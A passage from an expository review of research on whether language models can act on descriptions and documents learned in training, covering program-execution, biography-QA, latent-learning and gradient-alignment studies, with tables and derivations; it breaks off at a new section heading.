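In a separate set of runs, Cook and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 800 auxiliary programs and tested them on 200 held-out ones. Accuracy on the held-out programs generally rose with the number of auxiliary programs and with model size. The largest model did about as well after 100 auxiliary programs as the smallest did after 800.

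They also varied the number of executions for each auxiliary program, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a total of 200 programs. More executions apparently improved accuracy on both held-out programs and new inputs to the auxiliary ones. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' number task, by contrast, extra questions about each alias made the definitions useless, because the model could work out the number without them. Working out a random program from thirty results is much harder than narrowing down a number between 0 and 99. As long as using the code remains the easier way to get the right answer, the model should keep learning to use it from more executions.

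These runs don't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on more programs or on more executions of each program, because each run changes the total amount of training data along with the quantity being studied.

### Reading first and practising afterwards

The retroactive order works much less well when its second stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The June 2025 version reports that this mostly failed to help with programs the model had read earlier. The revised version reports that it did eventually help, but the model first memorised the executions of the auxiliary programs and learned to run held-out programs only after many more examples.

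Reinforcement learning was faster and more robust. The researchers used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. A correct answer in the required format earned +1, a wrong answer in that format earned 0, and a response without a final answer in that format earned −1. With Llama 3.1 8B, they also tried DPO, which trains the model on a fixed collection of good and bad answers. DPO did considerably better than supervised training, and GRPO did better still.

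Cook and colleagues suggest that GRPO's advantage may come from learning on the model's own answers. A plausible explanation is that supervised training supplies the steps and the result for every question about Trellip, so the model can lower its loss by memorising them instead of using the code it read earlier. Reinforcement learning supplies only a score, so the model has to produce the right answer itself to be rewarded. For a program it has read, the most direct way to do that is to recall the code and follow it. Unlike a memorised answer about Trellip, that habit would carry over to Vondar.

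This account implies that a model fresh from reading the code must already get some executions right, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces now and then. Accuracy after reading alone is low but not always negligible, which fits. Practice would then make the model use an existing ability much more often, as the bonus for German did in the chatbot experiment with film reviews. Unlike the chatbot experiment, this one shows a convincing effect on tasks that the model had not practised, namely the held-out programs, which never earned any reward.

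For the same amount of supervised training, the proactive order seems to work better. Implicit meta-learning would predict this, since practising on pairs would change how a model takes in later code, but forgetting is a simpler possible explanation. The model reads the held-out code just before the test in the proactive order, but in the retroactive order it reads the code first and then goes through thousands of executions of other programs. Prompting the model to write out Vondar's code right before the test would show whether it remembers the code equally well in both cases.

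Cook and colleagues compared the two-stage proactive order with a single run on Llama 3.1 8B that shuffled the auxiliary code, the executions and the held-out code together. The single run did worse when the held-out code appeared only a few times, but approached the two-stage result as the researchers repeated that code more often, each time with a different request. They think the early readings of the held-out code are probably wasted, because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to results.

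If their explanation is right, held-out code that appears only in the last tenth of the mixed run should be nearly as useful as code in the second stage of the proactive order. If it were equally useful anywhere in the run, the explanation would be wrong. Either way, the result makes the original chatbot experiment look less odd. Berglund and colleagues mixed all their documents together and needed hundreds of paraphrases for each chatbot, roughly as one would expect if a mixed run requires more repetition.

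### Familiar programs, ciphers and grammars

The second dataset has 702 problems from Leetcode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, each with a Python solution. GPT-4o wrote twenty word problems for every solution, and the researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. The Leetcode problems are well known, and the models could already answer many of the word problems without fine-tuning.

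The full proactive order still gave the highest accuracy on the held-out problems. With the retroactive order, however, the model did about as well as one trained on executions without reading the code first. Here the demonstrations helped whether or not training had also supplied the descriptions. This would be expected if demonstrations improve a model in some general way, or if they help it recall solutions it learned in pretraining. That is a reason for caution about results on familiar tasks, which include most of the tasks in the chatbot experiments.

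For the third dataset, the researchers invented three ciphers, Alice, Bob and Kevin, by altering well-known ones. The Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Alice also adds the letter's position in the message, so with a shift of 3 and positions counted from zero, "CAT" becomes "FEY". Bob replaces each letter with its opposite in a shifted alphabet. Kevin uses a key word in which each letter gives a shift, and adds or subtracts that shift depending on whether it is even or odd.

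The researchers trained GPT-4o first on Leetcode problems and then on the code of the ciphers, with no examples of encrypted messages. They compared it with a model that learned the ciphers from examples in which some shifts were much more common than others. They chose this imbalance to imitate the web, where a shift of 13 is common because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. The model trained on examples did worse when the shift varied. The model trained on code performed more evenly across shifts, and training on both the code and the imbalanced examples worked best.

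This extends the result to transfer between domains. The auxiliary tasks were interview problems and the held-out ones were ciphers, so the model can't have relied on close similarity between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' aliases all required the same two steps, and random arithmetic programs all use the same small set of operations, so neither of those experiments shows transfer between such different tasks. The cipher results also suggest that a description is useful even when demonstrations are plentiful, since it applies to cases that the demonstrations cover poorly.

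But the comparison is with training on examples, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done after reading the cipher code without the Leetcode stage. GPT-4o had seen a vast amount of code in pretraining and may have needed little help from the pairs. The test also used only three ciphers, all related to ciphers the model would have known.

The revised version adds a task without code, in which models write sentences that obey a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of smaller parts. For example, a sentence might be either "zib mov" or another sentence with "zib" before it and "mov" after it. This rule permits "zib zib mov mov" but forbids "zib mov mov", so a writer has to keep track of how many more "mov"s are needed. The researchers trained models on invented grammars, only some of which came with example sentences, and then asked for sentences that obey the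 grammars without examples.

After both stages of the proactive order, the models wrote valid sentences far more often than picking random words from the grammar's vocabulary would. After either stage alone, they did about as well as random picking. The retroactive order also worked with supervised training, though less well, so it doesn't always require reinforcement learning.

The models wrote these sentences without any chain of thought, so the grammars are the study's best evidence that a model can act on a description without first reciting it. The comparison with random words also tests whether a model has merely associated a grammar with "zib" and "mov", much as GPT-3 could associate Quokka with its fixed phrase. That association would supply the vocabulary but not the word order, so it should do no better than random words. The task is easier than arithmetic in another respect, though,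 because the model can choose which valid sentence to write and may stick to short, simple ones.

### One instruction for a hundred examples

Cook and colleagues claim in the title of their revised paper that an instruction is worth 100 examples. In the experiment behind this claim, models that had completed the first stage on random arithmetic either read the code of a new program or trained on its executions. Reading a single piece of code worked at least as well as training on up to 100 executions, with or without chain of thought.

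This result makes sense because Vondar's code states the whole rule in a few lines, whereas a model trained on executions has to infer that the rule changes when three times the input exceeds 10. A hundred examples can easily be too few to show where the change occurs. The code doesn't give the model practice in applying the rule, but the first stage provides that practice through other programs.

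That first stage has a price, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge. In the main experiment it takes 3,000 executions and 100 pieces of code. If a developer wants to teach a model $n$ new programs, and would otherwise need 100 executions for each, reading the code requires fewer documents in total only when

$$3{,}100 + n < 100n, \qquad \text{that is, when } n \geq 32.$$

A developer with five programs to teach a model would do better to write examples for each, but one with thousands would save a lot of work by not writing examples for every program. This is only a rough guide, since a worked execution can be longer than the code it illustrates, and a smaller first stage of training might do nearly as well.

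The calculation also assumes that 100 executions would be enough for a model that had skipped the first stage. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models that learned from executions had also been through the first stage. The researchers did this to make the comparison fair, and it ensured that both groups knew the format and had practised arithmetic. But the ratio of one to 100 therefore describes models already prepared to learn from code, and an ordinary model might need more or fewer executions.

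Training on the code and training on 100 executions give roughly equal accuracy, but it is well short of what a model achieves with the code in its prompt. A developer who needs reliable results could keep adding executions. The developer could also skip training and include the instructions in every prompt. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes the method as a trade in which the developer uses computing power for fine-tuning to avoid long text in the context. The financial cost here was small, with data generation and fine-tuning of GPT-4o totaling just over $500 in the June 2025 version.

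### Format, practice or pairing

The first stage probably taught the models more than how to lay out an answer. A model should learn a format from a few dozen examples, yet accuracy on held-out programs kept rising as the researchers increased the number of auxiliary programs from 100 towards 800. In the retroactive order, supervised training showed the model the right format from the first example, but its ability to run held-out programs still lagged well behind the memorised answers, so a missing format can't explain the lag. The grammar results also support this, since the layout of the answer there is just a string of words.

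The executions might also have helped in a broader way, unrelated to the code they were paired with, and this is harder to rule out. If a model has read only Vondar's code and is asked what Vondar returns for 5, it may treat Vondar as an unknown word or ask for a definition. Thousands of executions teach it that such questions have answers, and that it should work them out step by step from memory. A model that remembers Vondar's code might then succeed even if no training document had contained Trellip's code.

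A model can easily fail to run a program for reasons other than ignorance of the program. In the June 2025 version, the researchers mixed 1,000 general mathematics problems with the held-out code in the second stage of the proactive order, so that the model would not lose its ability to follow instructions. They call this crucial for running the programs successfully. The mathematics problems contain nothing about Vondar, but without them the model could not use what it had read.

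A control with only executions of the auxiliary programs in the first stage, and the usual held-out code in the second, would settle whether the auxiliary code was needed. Cook and colleagues do not report one. The closest experiment, in an appendix, is a model trained by reinforcement learning on executions without reading the code of any program, auxiliary or held-out. It shows what a model can learn from executions alone. But its score on held-out programs doesn't show whether the auxiliary code was needed, because a model that has never read Vondar can't run it, however well it has learned to use code.

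The missing control would be most informative without chain of thought. A worked answer about Trellip states that −10 plus 6 is −4, which reveals part of the program, much as the thinking lines in the chatbot demonstrations revealed each chatbot's task. Bare answers avoid this. The broader explanation also accounts less well for correct bare answers, because a model that has to output "11" immediately can't be helped by a habit of writing out steps from memory. The modest success of direct answers and the sentences that obey unpractised grammars are therefore the best evidence that the pairs matter. A second control could mismatch the auxiliary pairs, like the one proposed for the chatbots, so that Trellip's name goes with one program's code and another program's results.

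## Does the same pattern appear when a model answers questions about documents it has read?

The work on programs lacks a control in which the model is trained on demonstrations without auxiliary descriptions. Research on how language models learn facts has a close counterpart to that control. In this research, a biography or an encyclopedia article serves as the description, and a question with its answer serves as the demonstration. The training data includes both the document and the questions for some people or films, but only the document for others. The test is whether the model can answer questions about the second group when the document isn't in the prompt.

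Answering a question about a document is easier to define than acting on a description, because the experimenter can compare the answer with a fact in the document. It is also a different ability, since a biography that says where someone was born contains the answer, whereas Aardvark's descriptions contain no calling codes. Success with documents would therefore show only that pairs help a model retrieve what it has read, which is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a description.

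### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small transformers on them from scratch, so the models could not know any answers from earlier training. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. Six questions cover the same facts, for example "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and an answer must match exactly to count as correct.

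The experiment compared two ways of training a model on everyone's biographies and on questions about half of the people. In mixed training, the model saw biographies and questions together from the start, with questions making up 80% of the text. In the retroactive order, it read only biographies first and was then fine-tuned on the questions. With one biography per person, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half of the people after mixed training, but only 9.7% when the questions came afterwards.

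The second model had memorised the biographies. It predicted the facts in them with over 99% accuracy, and after fine-tuning it could answer the training questions almost perfectly. A model more than five times as large, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, did no better on questions about the other half.

During mixed training, the model first learned to answer the training questions, and then learned the biographies of the same people. Only later did it get better at the other half's biographies, and then at answering questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The model seems to have stored the first facts in a form suited to answering questions, and gradually learned to store biographies in the same form. This is the kind of transfer that the pairs are supposed to produce, but there was no run with questions about people whose biographies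 the model had never read.

These were small models from 2023, but later work has found the same contrast. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a shuffled mixture of biographies and questions beat training in two stages by over 38 points on held-out questions. Both models had stored the biographies and learned to answer the training questions.

### Varied biographies

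Adding the questions afterwards worked much better when the model had read several versions of each biography. The table gives accuracy on the half of the people without training questions:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy with questions added afterwards |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
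| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. If the employer always comes fifth, a model can predict it from the four facts before it instead of from the name, but a question supplies only the name. The results for individual facts support this explanation. With one biography in the fixed order, the birth date came directly after the name, and the model got it right 33% of the time, far more often than any other fact.

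This explanation doesn't easily apply to the chatbots, because a one-sentence description has no other facts between the name and the task. Paraphrases may therefore help for different reasons in the chatbot and biography cases.

Another result bears on whether the held-out descriptions themselves need paraphrases, which the chatbot experiment left open. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each and no training questions, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead had no such benefit, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. At least for facts, then, varied documents about some people can teach a model how to store a single document about someone else.

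### Questions before documents

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the proactive order on real articles. They trained Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about subjects from that year. The model had to answer questions about 256 films after training on the articles about them. Another 1,720 film articles, with about five questions each, served as auxiliary material.

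In the runs below, training always ended with the test articles, and only the stage before them changed:

| Training before the test articles | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Auxiliary articles only | 26.9% | – |
| Auxiliary questions only | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Questions, then their articles | 32.5% | 54.6% |
| Questions and articles together | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Questions, then questions and articles together | 48.1% | – |

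This comparison includes the control that the studies of chatbots and programs lack. For the smaller model, neither the auxiliary questions nor the auxiliary articles helped much alone, but together they added almost 18 points. Learning the answer format can't explain that gain, because the questions alone would have taught the format. Even the model in the first row had trained on 64 questions to keep it from forgetting the format. The larger model gained 8 points from the questions alone and 21 from the questions and articles together, so more of its gain could come from general practice at answering questions.

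One remaining alternative is that seeing questions and articles in the same stage teaches a model to keep its ability to answer while it absorbs new text, even if the questions are about other films. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on questions first and their articles afterwards, its accuracy on those questions fell from almost perfect to 30%. They did not try pairing auxiliary questions with auxiliary articles about different films.

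Jiang and colleagues varied the order of questions and articles within the auxiliary stage. When all three repetitions of an item came together, accuracy was 38.2% with the questions before their article. With the questions after it, accuracy was 27.2%, about the same as with no auxiliary stage. When the training cycled through the whole set three times, the difference was smaller, with 45.9% for questions first and 43.2% for articles first. That makes sense, because after the first cycle every article comes both before and after its questions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn how people will ask for knowledge before it learns to take in dense documents.

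The retroactive order was much less effective here, as it was for programs. Training on all the articles and then on the auxiliary questions gave 30.3% accuracy with the smaller model and 46.4% with the larger. Mixing everything together gave intermediate results of 39.4% and 57.1%. Forgetting the test articles during training on the questions is an unlikely explanation in this setting, because accuracy stayed at 30.2% when the researchers included those articles in the question stage.

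Most of the benefit remained when the subject changed. When the auxiliary material covered everything except films, the smaller model scored 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual order of articles first and questions afterwards. A model prepared on those Wikipedia articles also learned Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies better, scoring 58.1% instead of 29.6%. But even the best of these models did much worse than Llama 2 without this training but with the article in its prompt, which scored 72.2% at the smaller size and 78.2% at the larger.

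Results with newer models are less uniform. *IKnow* (2025) continued training Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B on new documents, using instruction-style tasks. These tasks beat plain training on the text in 19 of 24 comparisons, but the versions designed to convey knowledge consistently helped only the Llama model. The study doesn't isolate transfer from some documents to others, so it is weak evidence either way about pairs.

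### Thousands of pairs without transfer

Lampinen and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with prompting, described in the opening section, contains a less encouraging result for pairs. In the training data, the name always came before the description for the fictional celebrities used in the test, but a second group of celebrities appeared in both orders, in separate examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash could have learned from this second group that a fact stated in one direction also holds in the other.

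The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on the tested group, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Whichever description it was given, it always chose names that had followed a description in training. It seems to have learned from the second group which names tend to end a sentence, and this led it to wrong answers on the tested group.

Lampinen and colleagues propose to close the gap by having a language model write out more of what the training data implies. In one version, the model rephrases and reverses each sentence. In another, it reads the whole dataset in its prompt, then states what follows from each document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original and generated text together raised accuracy on the celebrity questions to about the level of prompting, and it beat prompting on several other tests. It was still difficult to make inferences about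 a category when training gave only one fact about it.

Unlike auxiliary pairs, this remedy adds the reversed statement about the tested celebrity to the training data, so the model no longer has to make that inference itself. The equivalent for Pangolin would be to have a model read the description and write some German replies, and then to train on those replies. That may be sensible in practice, but Pangolin's task would no longer be held out.

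*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, tests the limits of transfer more severely. The researchers ask whether neural networks pick up information that is of no use for the task at hand, as rats did in the experiments that gave the paper its title. Those rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a transformer from scratch on 20,000 relations between invented entities and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. The model's accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero, even though it had seen 99% of the relations in both directions.

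Another experiment resembles the design with descriptions and demonstrations even more closely. It uses 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some documents define a codebook, some use it to encode a message, and some do both. In some codebooks, a few entries are defined but never used to encode a message. The model could recite these entries, and it could use them correctly when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it almost always failed to use them correctly, although it had seen very many other entries both defined and used.

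This is hard to reconcile with the 86.6% from mixed training on biographies. The direction of the facts could explain the failure on reversals, since a biography and a question both go from the name to the fact, but it wouldn't explain the codebook result, where nothing is reversed. Perhaps the model learned each codebook from the encoded messages, so training didn't require it to connect them with definitions in other documents. But the model that learned biographies could have taken the same shortcut, and it still generalised. One difference is that training included no questions about the held-out people, whereas the unused entries belonged to codebooks that the model had practised extensively. Nobody has tested whether this matters.

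Lampinen and colleagues discuss the chatbots and the programs as apparent exceptions. They point out that accuracy in those studies is usually low, and that a chain of associations from Latent AI to Pangolin to German might be enough to produce a German reply. This explanation is plausible for the German replies but much weaker for the programs, because no association between words gives the right output for a new number.

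Their own solution is to retrieve the relevant training document and put it in the prompt. With a perfect retrieval system, which always included a useful document, the transformer did very well on both the reversals and the codebooks. Without training documents that showed a statement and its use side by side, however, accuracy was only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. Pairs within one document taught the model to use information in its prompt, much as instruction tuning does, but pairs spread over separate documents didn't teach it to use information in its parameters. Retrieval also doesn't require the developer to guess in advance how the model will have to use each document, as generating extra training data does.

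### When rewriting is enough

The most recent work suggests that rewriting a document can make its content usable without any auxiliary pairs, but that close paraphrases are not the best kind of rewriting. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 36 new research papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. They kept the amount of text about each document constant and compared repeating it, paraphrasing it, and rewriting it as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.

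In a setup close to the original pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model got the following share of multiple-choice questions right:

| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences from the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The original, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% | 49.2% |
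| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing here, and Lee and colleagues found that they help only with smaller batches. The rewritten versions helped larger models more and hardly helped the smallest, which had one billion parameters. Blog posts and textbook chapters worked about as well as questions and answers, so the benefit didn't depend on the question format. The gains are modest, though, and the models answered questions about documents that had been rewritten for their training, so the results don't show whether the benefit transfers to other documents.

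A model trained on paraphrased biographies scored 96.6%, while one trained with questions mixed in early scored 86.6%. The first model still trained afterwards on questions about half of the people, but the same questions had been nearly useless to a model that had read only one version of each biography. The varied biographies must have made the facts retrievable, and the questions may have done little more than show the model what to answer. With only one version of each biography, the model needed the questions while it was learning the biographies, not afterwards. Varied text and early questions can therefore substitute for each other when the task is to retrieve a fact.

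In the original chatbot experiment, demonstrations had no effect without paraphrases. But that experiment had only three auxiliary chatbots, while the successful experiments on facts included questions about 1,720 articles or 50,000 people. A large number of pairs isn't sufficient, since training on 19,800 reversed relations failed, but three may have been too few to replace the paraphrases.

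## What could be changing inside the model?

Mixing questions in early and varying the wording of documents both made facts easier to use, but they may work in different ways. Early questions can change how a model stores the documents it trains on next, while later questions can only change how it uses documents it has already stored. Researchers have proposed an explanation of each kind for the effect of pairs. In the first, gradient alignment, training on pairs brings the model to a point where an update on a new description also improves its performance of the task. In the second, learned retrieval, the pairs teach the model to look up stored descriptions and use them.

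### How an update on one document affects another

Suppose a model takes one training step on the description of Pangolin. Let $L_{\text{desc}}$ be its loss on that description and $L_{\text{demo}}$ its loss on a German reply from Pangolin, with gradients $g_{\text{desc}}$ and $g_{\text{demo}}$ at the current parameters $\theta$. A step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{desc}}$. If the step is small, the loss on the reply is nearly a straight line over that distance, so

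$$L_{\text{demo}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{desc}}) \approx L_{\text{demo}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{desc}} \cdot g_{\text{demo}}.$$

The dot product on the right multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. The model never trains on the German reply. The reply's gradient appears only because we want to know how the step affects the loss on that reply.

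Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has gradient (3, 4) on the description and (4, 3) on the reply. The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so a training step on the description with $\eta = 0.01$ lowers the loss on the reply by about 0.24. If the reply's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, and the step does not change that loss, to first order. All these gradients have length 5, so the two dot products differ only because the directions do. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 0.96 in the first case and 0 in the second.

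On this account, training on Heron's pairs moves the model from something like the second case towards the first, for Pangolin as well as for Heron. Cook and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the proactive order: the first stage makes the gradient from a new program's code predict the updates the model needs to run it. They did not measure this.

Explaining the effect by gradient alignment is partly circular. If a small step on Pangolin's description improves its German replies, then the two gradients must have a positive dot product, whatever the reason. Finding alignment therefore confirms that the effect exists for a single update, but doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce it.

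### Why ordinary training might align gradients

One possible reason comes from research on meta-learning. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that repeatedly picks a task, takes several ordinary training steps on it, and moves the starting parameters towards the result. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, this procedure increases the dot product between gradients.

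The calculation is short for two steps, first on document 1 and then on document 2. By the time of the second step, the parameters have moved, so the second gradient is no longer $g_2$ but roughly $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$. Here $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second loss, which gives the rate at which $g_2$ changes as the parameters move. The two steps together lead to

$$\theta - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1.$$

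Averaging over the two possible orders turns the last term into

$$\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,(H_2\, g_1 + H_1\, g_2) = \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\,(g_1 \cdot g_2),$$

which points in the direction that raises the dot product fastest. Two successive steps therefore push the gradients towards alignment, although no one designed the training to do so. A single step on both documents at once lacks this term. This is why Reptile needs more than one step per task, and why, with only one, it amounts to ordinary training on a mixture of tasks.

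The push is weak because it depends on the square of the step size. Kedia, Chinthakindi and Ryu (2021) call it a small component of the update in MAML and Reptile. It is also less specific in ordinary training than in Reptile, which takes successive steps on the same task. In a shuffled dataset, the document after Heron's description is usually about something else. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that matched pairs might still end up more aligned than mismatched ones, because aligning a definition with answers that contradict it worsens the training loss more than aligning it with answers that fit.

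Batch size matters too. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that training with small but finite steps on shuffled batches stays close, on average, to the path of steepest descent on a modified loss:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big\lVert \nabla L_k(\theta) \big\rVert^2.$$

$L$ is the loss on all the data and $L_k$ is the loss on the $k$-th of $m$ batches. The average squared length in the extra term splits into two parts:

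$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \nabla L_k - \nabla L \rVert^2.$$

The second part is the variance of the gradients between batches. It is larger with small batches, because they differ more from one another, and it is zero when one batch contains all the data. If the gradients keep their lengths, lowering the variance means making them point in more similar directions.

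But the sum of the two parts depends only on the gradients' lengths. In the two-parameter example, the average squared length is 25 whether the second gradient is (4, 3) or (4, −3). When the gradients are aligned, the first part is 24.5 and the variance is 0.5. When they are perpendicular, each part is 12.5. Training on all the data at once keeps only the first part, so it penalises alignment. Small batches remove that disadvantage, so they favour alignment compared with large batches, but the full penalty gives no direct reason to align gradients of a fixed length. A model can also reduce the penalty by making the gradients shorter.

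### Measured gradients and batch size

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for gradient alignment in their experiment with reliable and unreliable tags. During stage 1 training, they calculated gradients for definitions reserved for stage 2 and for questions about the same aliases. They measured the cosine similarity between each definition's gradient and the gradients of its own questions, then averaged over questions and definitions. Across ten seeds, the average was higher for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag.

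The model hadn't trained on any of these definitions, and the tags were random strings, so the difference must come from stage 1. This is good evidence that earlier pairs affect how the model updates on later descriptions.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. The researchers also measured the squared distance between gradients, which is closer to the variance in Smith and colleagues' analysis. By that measure, the tags did not differ, or possibly differed in the opposite direction, probably because the reliable tag's gradients were longer. For example, doubling (3, 4) and (4, 3) to (6, 8) and (8, 6) leaves their cosine similarity at 0.96 but raises the squared distance from 2 to 8. The gradients aligned as the hypothesis predicts, but the quantity that small batches are supposed to reduce did not fall. For the aliases in stage 1, which the model had trained on, all three measures showed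 more alignment for matched pairs than for mismatched ones.

Longer gradients might also help directly, by making the updates from reliable definitions larger. But the researchers mostly used Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales each update, so it is hard to know how much this would help. The rescaling also makes the formula for a plain gradient step only a rough guide to their experiment.

Their other evidence is that the effect faded as batches grew. This fits Smith and colleagues' analysis, in which the penalty on variance weakens with larger batches. But overall performance also fell, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the fading is hard to attribute to the penalty. They conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but its cause is unclear.

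Comparing batch sizes at equal overall accuracy would help, but varying the alignment itself would be a stronger test. Kedia and colleagues propose an algorithm that separately calculates the push towards a larger dot product and lets the experimenter choose its weight. If a higher weight restored the gap between the tags in training with large batches, alignment would seem much more likely to be a cause.

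### Looking up what the model has stored

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their version of the second account selective retrieval. In stage 1, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and it learns to retrieve those with the reliable tag because they help it answer questions. In stage 2, it stores new definitions in similar places to earlier ones with the same tag, so it again retrieves the reliable ones more often. The chatbot version needs no tags. Training on Heron's replies would teach the model to retrieve whatever it has stored about the chatbot named in the prompt and act on it, and it would then do the same for Pangolin.

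The two accounts can both be true, because the first explains why training produces the effect and the second explains how the parameters implement it. Retrieval would produce alignment. If a model already looks up descriptions and acts on them, storing Pangolin's description will immediately improve its German replies, so the two gradients will have a positive dot product. The cosine measurements therefore can't distinguish between the accounts.

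To test selective retrieval, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activity. After stage 1, they gave the model questions about aliases and trained the probes to predict whether the alias had a definition in training and, if so, which tag it had. Guessing would be right half the time. The probes failed at both tasks when the definitions had the usual order of tag, alias, name, but succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name.

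The difference makes sense because these models learn to predict each word from the words before it. In the second order, the tag follows the alias, so the model learns to predict the tag from the alias, and an alias in a question can activate that association. In the first order, the model never has to make this prediction. The successful probe may therefore show only that the model memorised the next word. Even apart from this, a successful probe never proves that a model uses the information.

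A failed probe is some evidence that the model doesn't represent an alias's tag when it answers, which counts against the idea that it recalls an unreliable tag and then disregards the definition. The gap between the tags appeared with both word orders, so the model evidently doesn't need to recall the tag to produce the gap. But a linear probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form.

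The failure to detect whether an alias had a definition is harder to reconcile with retrieval in general. If the model retrieves definitions, its activity should differ between aliases that have one and aliases that don't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a refined version in which the model looks only where it keeps reliable definitions, and gets random noise if there is nothing there. They find this plausible, but can't explain why a probe would fail to distinguish noise from a real definition. Each retrieved name may produce different activity, with no common feature for a linear probe to find.

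### What the order of training can show

The two accounts make different predictions about descriptions that the model read before it saw any demonstrations (the retroactive order). If training on pairs only improves how the model learns from later descriptions, it won't help with these earlier ones. If it teaches retrieval, it should help with any description that the model has stored in a usable form. Both accounts predict success when the descriptions come after the pairs (the proactive order).

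The retroactive order did work for programs and grammars, as described in the section on running programs. Cook and colleagues propose that this happens because practice with the auxiliary programs changes parameters that all the programs share, which can activate what the model learned earlier about the held-out ones. This supports the idea that part of the change is in how the model retrieves what it has learned.

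I think the inference is moderately strong. It suggests that better learning from later descriptions isn't the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. The proactive order worked better with supervised training, which could be because the model learned more from later descriptions or because it forgot some of what it had learned in the retroactive order. The inference also doesn't prove that the model learned retrieval from the pairs, because the control without auxiliary code is missing here too, and reading the code first added little on the familiar Leetcode problems.

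A broader version of gradient alignment is consistent with the retroactive order. By the formula above, a step on an execution of Trellip changes the loss on an execution of Vondar by $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two executions' gradients. If those gradients are aligned, practising Trellip improves performance on Vondar without any further reading. This doesn't explain why the gradients would be aligned when the model has read Vondar but never run it. The most natural explanation is that both executions rely on the same way of looking up code.

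In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, later training on questions worked well only if the model had read varied versions of each biography. Practice can apparently teach a model to retrieve facts only if it has stored them in a suitable form.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a similar condition mathematically. Fine-tuning on some facts makes others retrievable if it covers enough of the templates that expressed those other facts in the model's original training. More versions of each fact make this easier, and more possible templates make it harder. If this also holds for chatbots, it would help explain why demonstrations didn't help without paraphrases.

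Demonstrations can even make a model less likely to retrieve what it has stored. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on questions about poorly stored facts reduces accuracy on other questions. The model can learn to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. Similarly, a model that has not yet learned Heron's description may learn from Heron's replies without learning to use descriptions.

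A model may also recall a fact without being able to use it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which a model can use to draw inferences, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. A linear probe's success at reading a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor than recall of whether the model could use the fact. This result held after controlling for recall and for how often the subject appears.

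### Where a model stores a new fact

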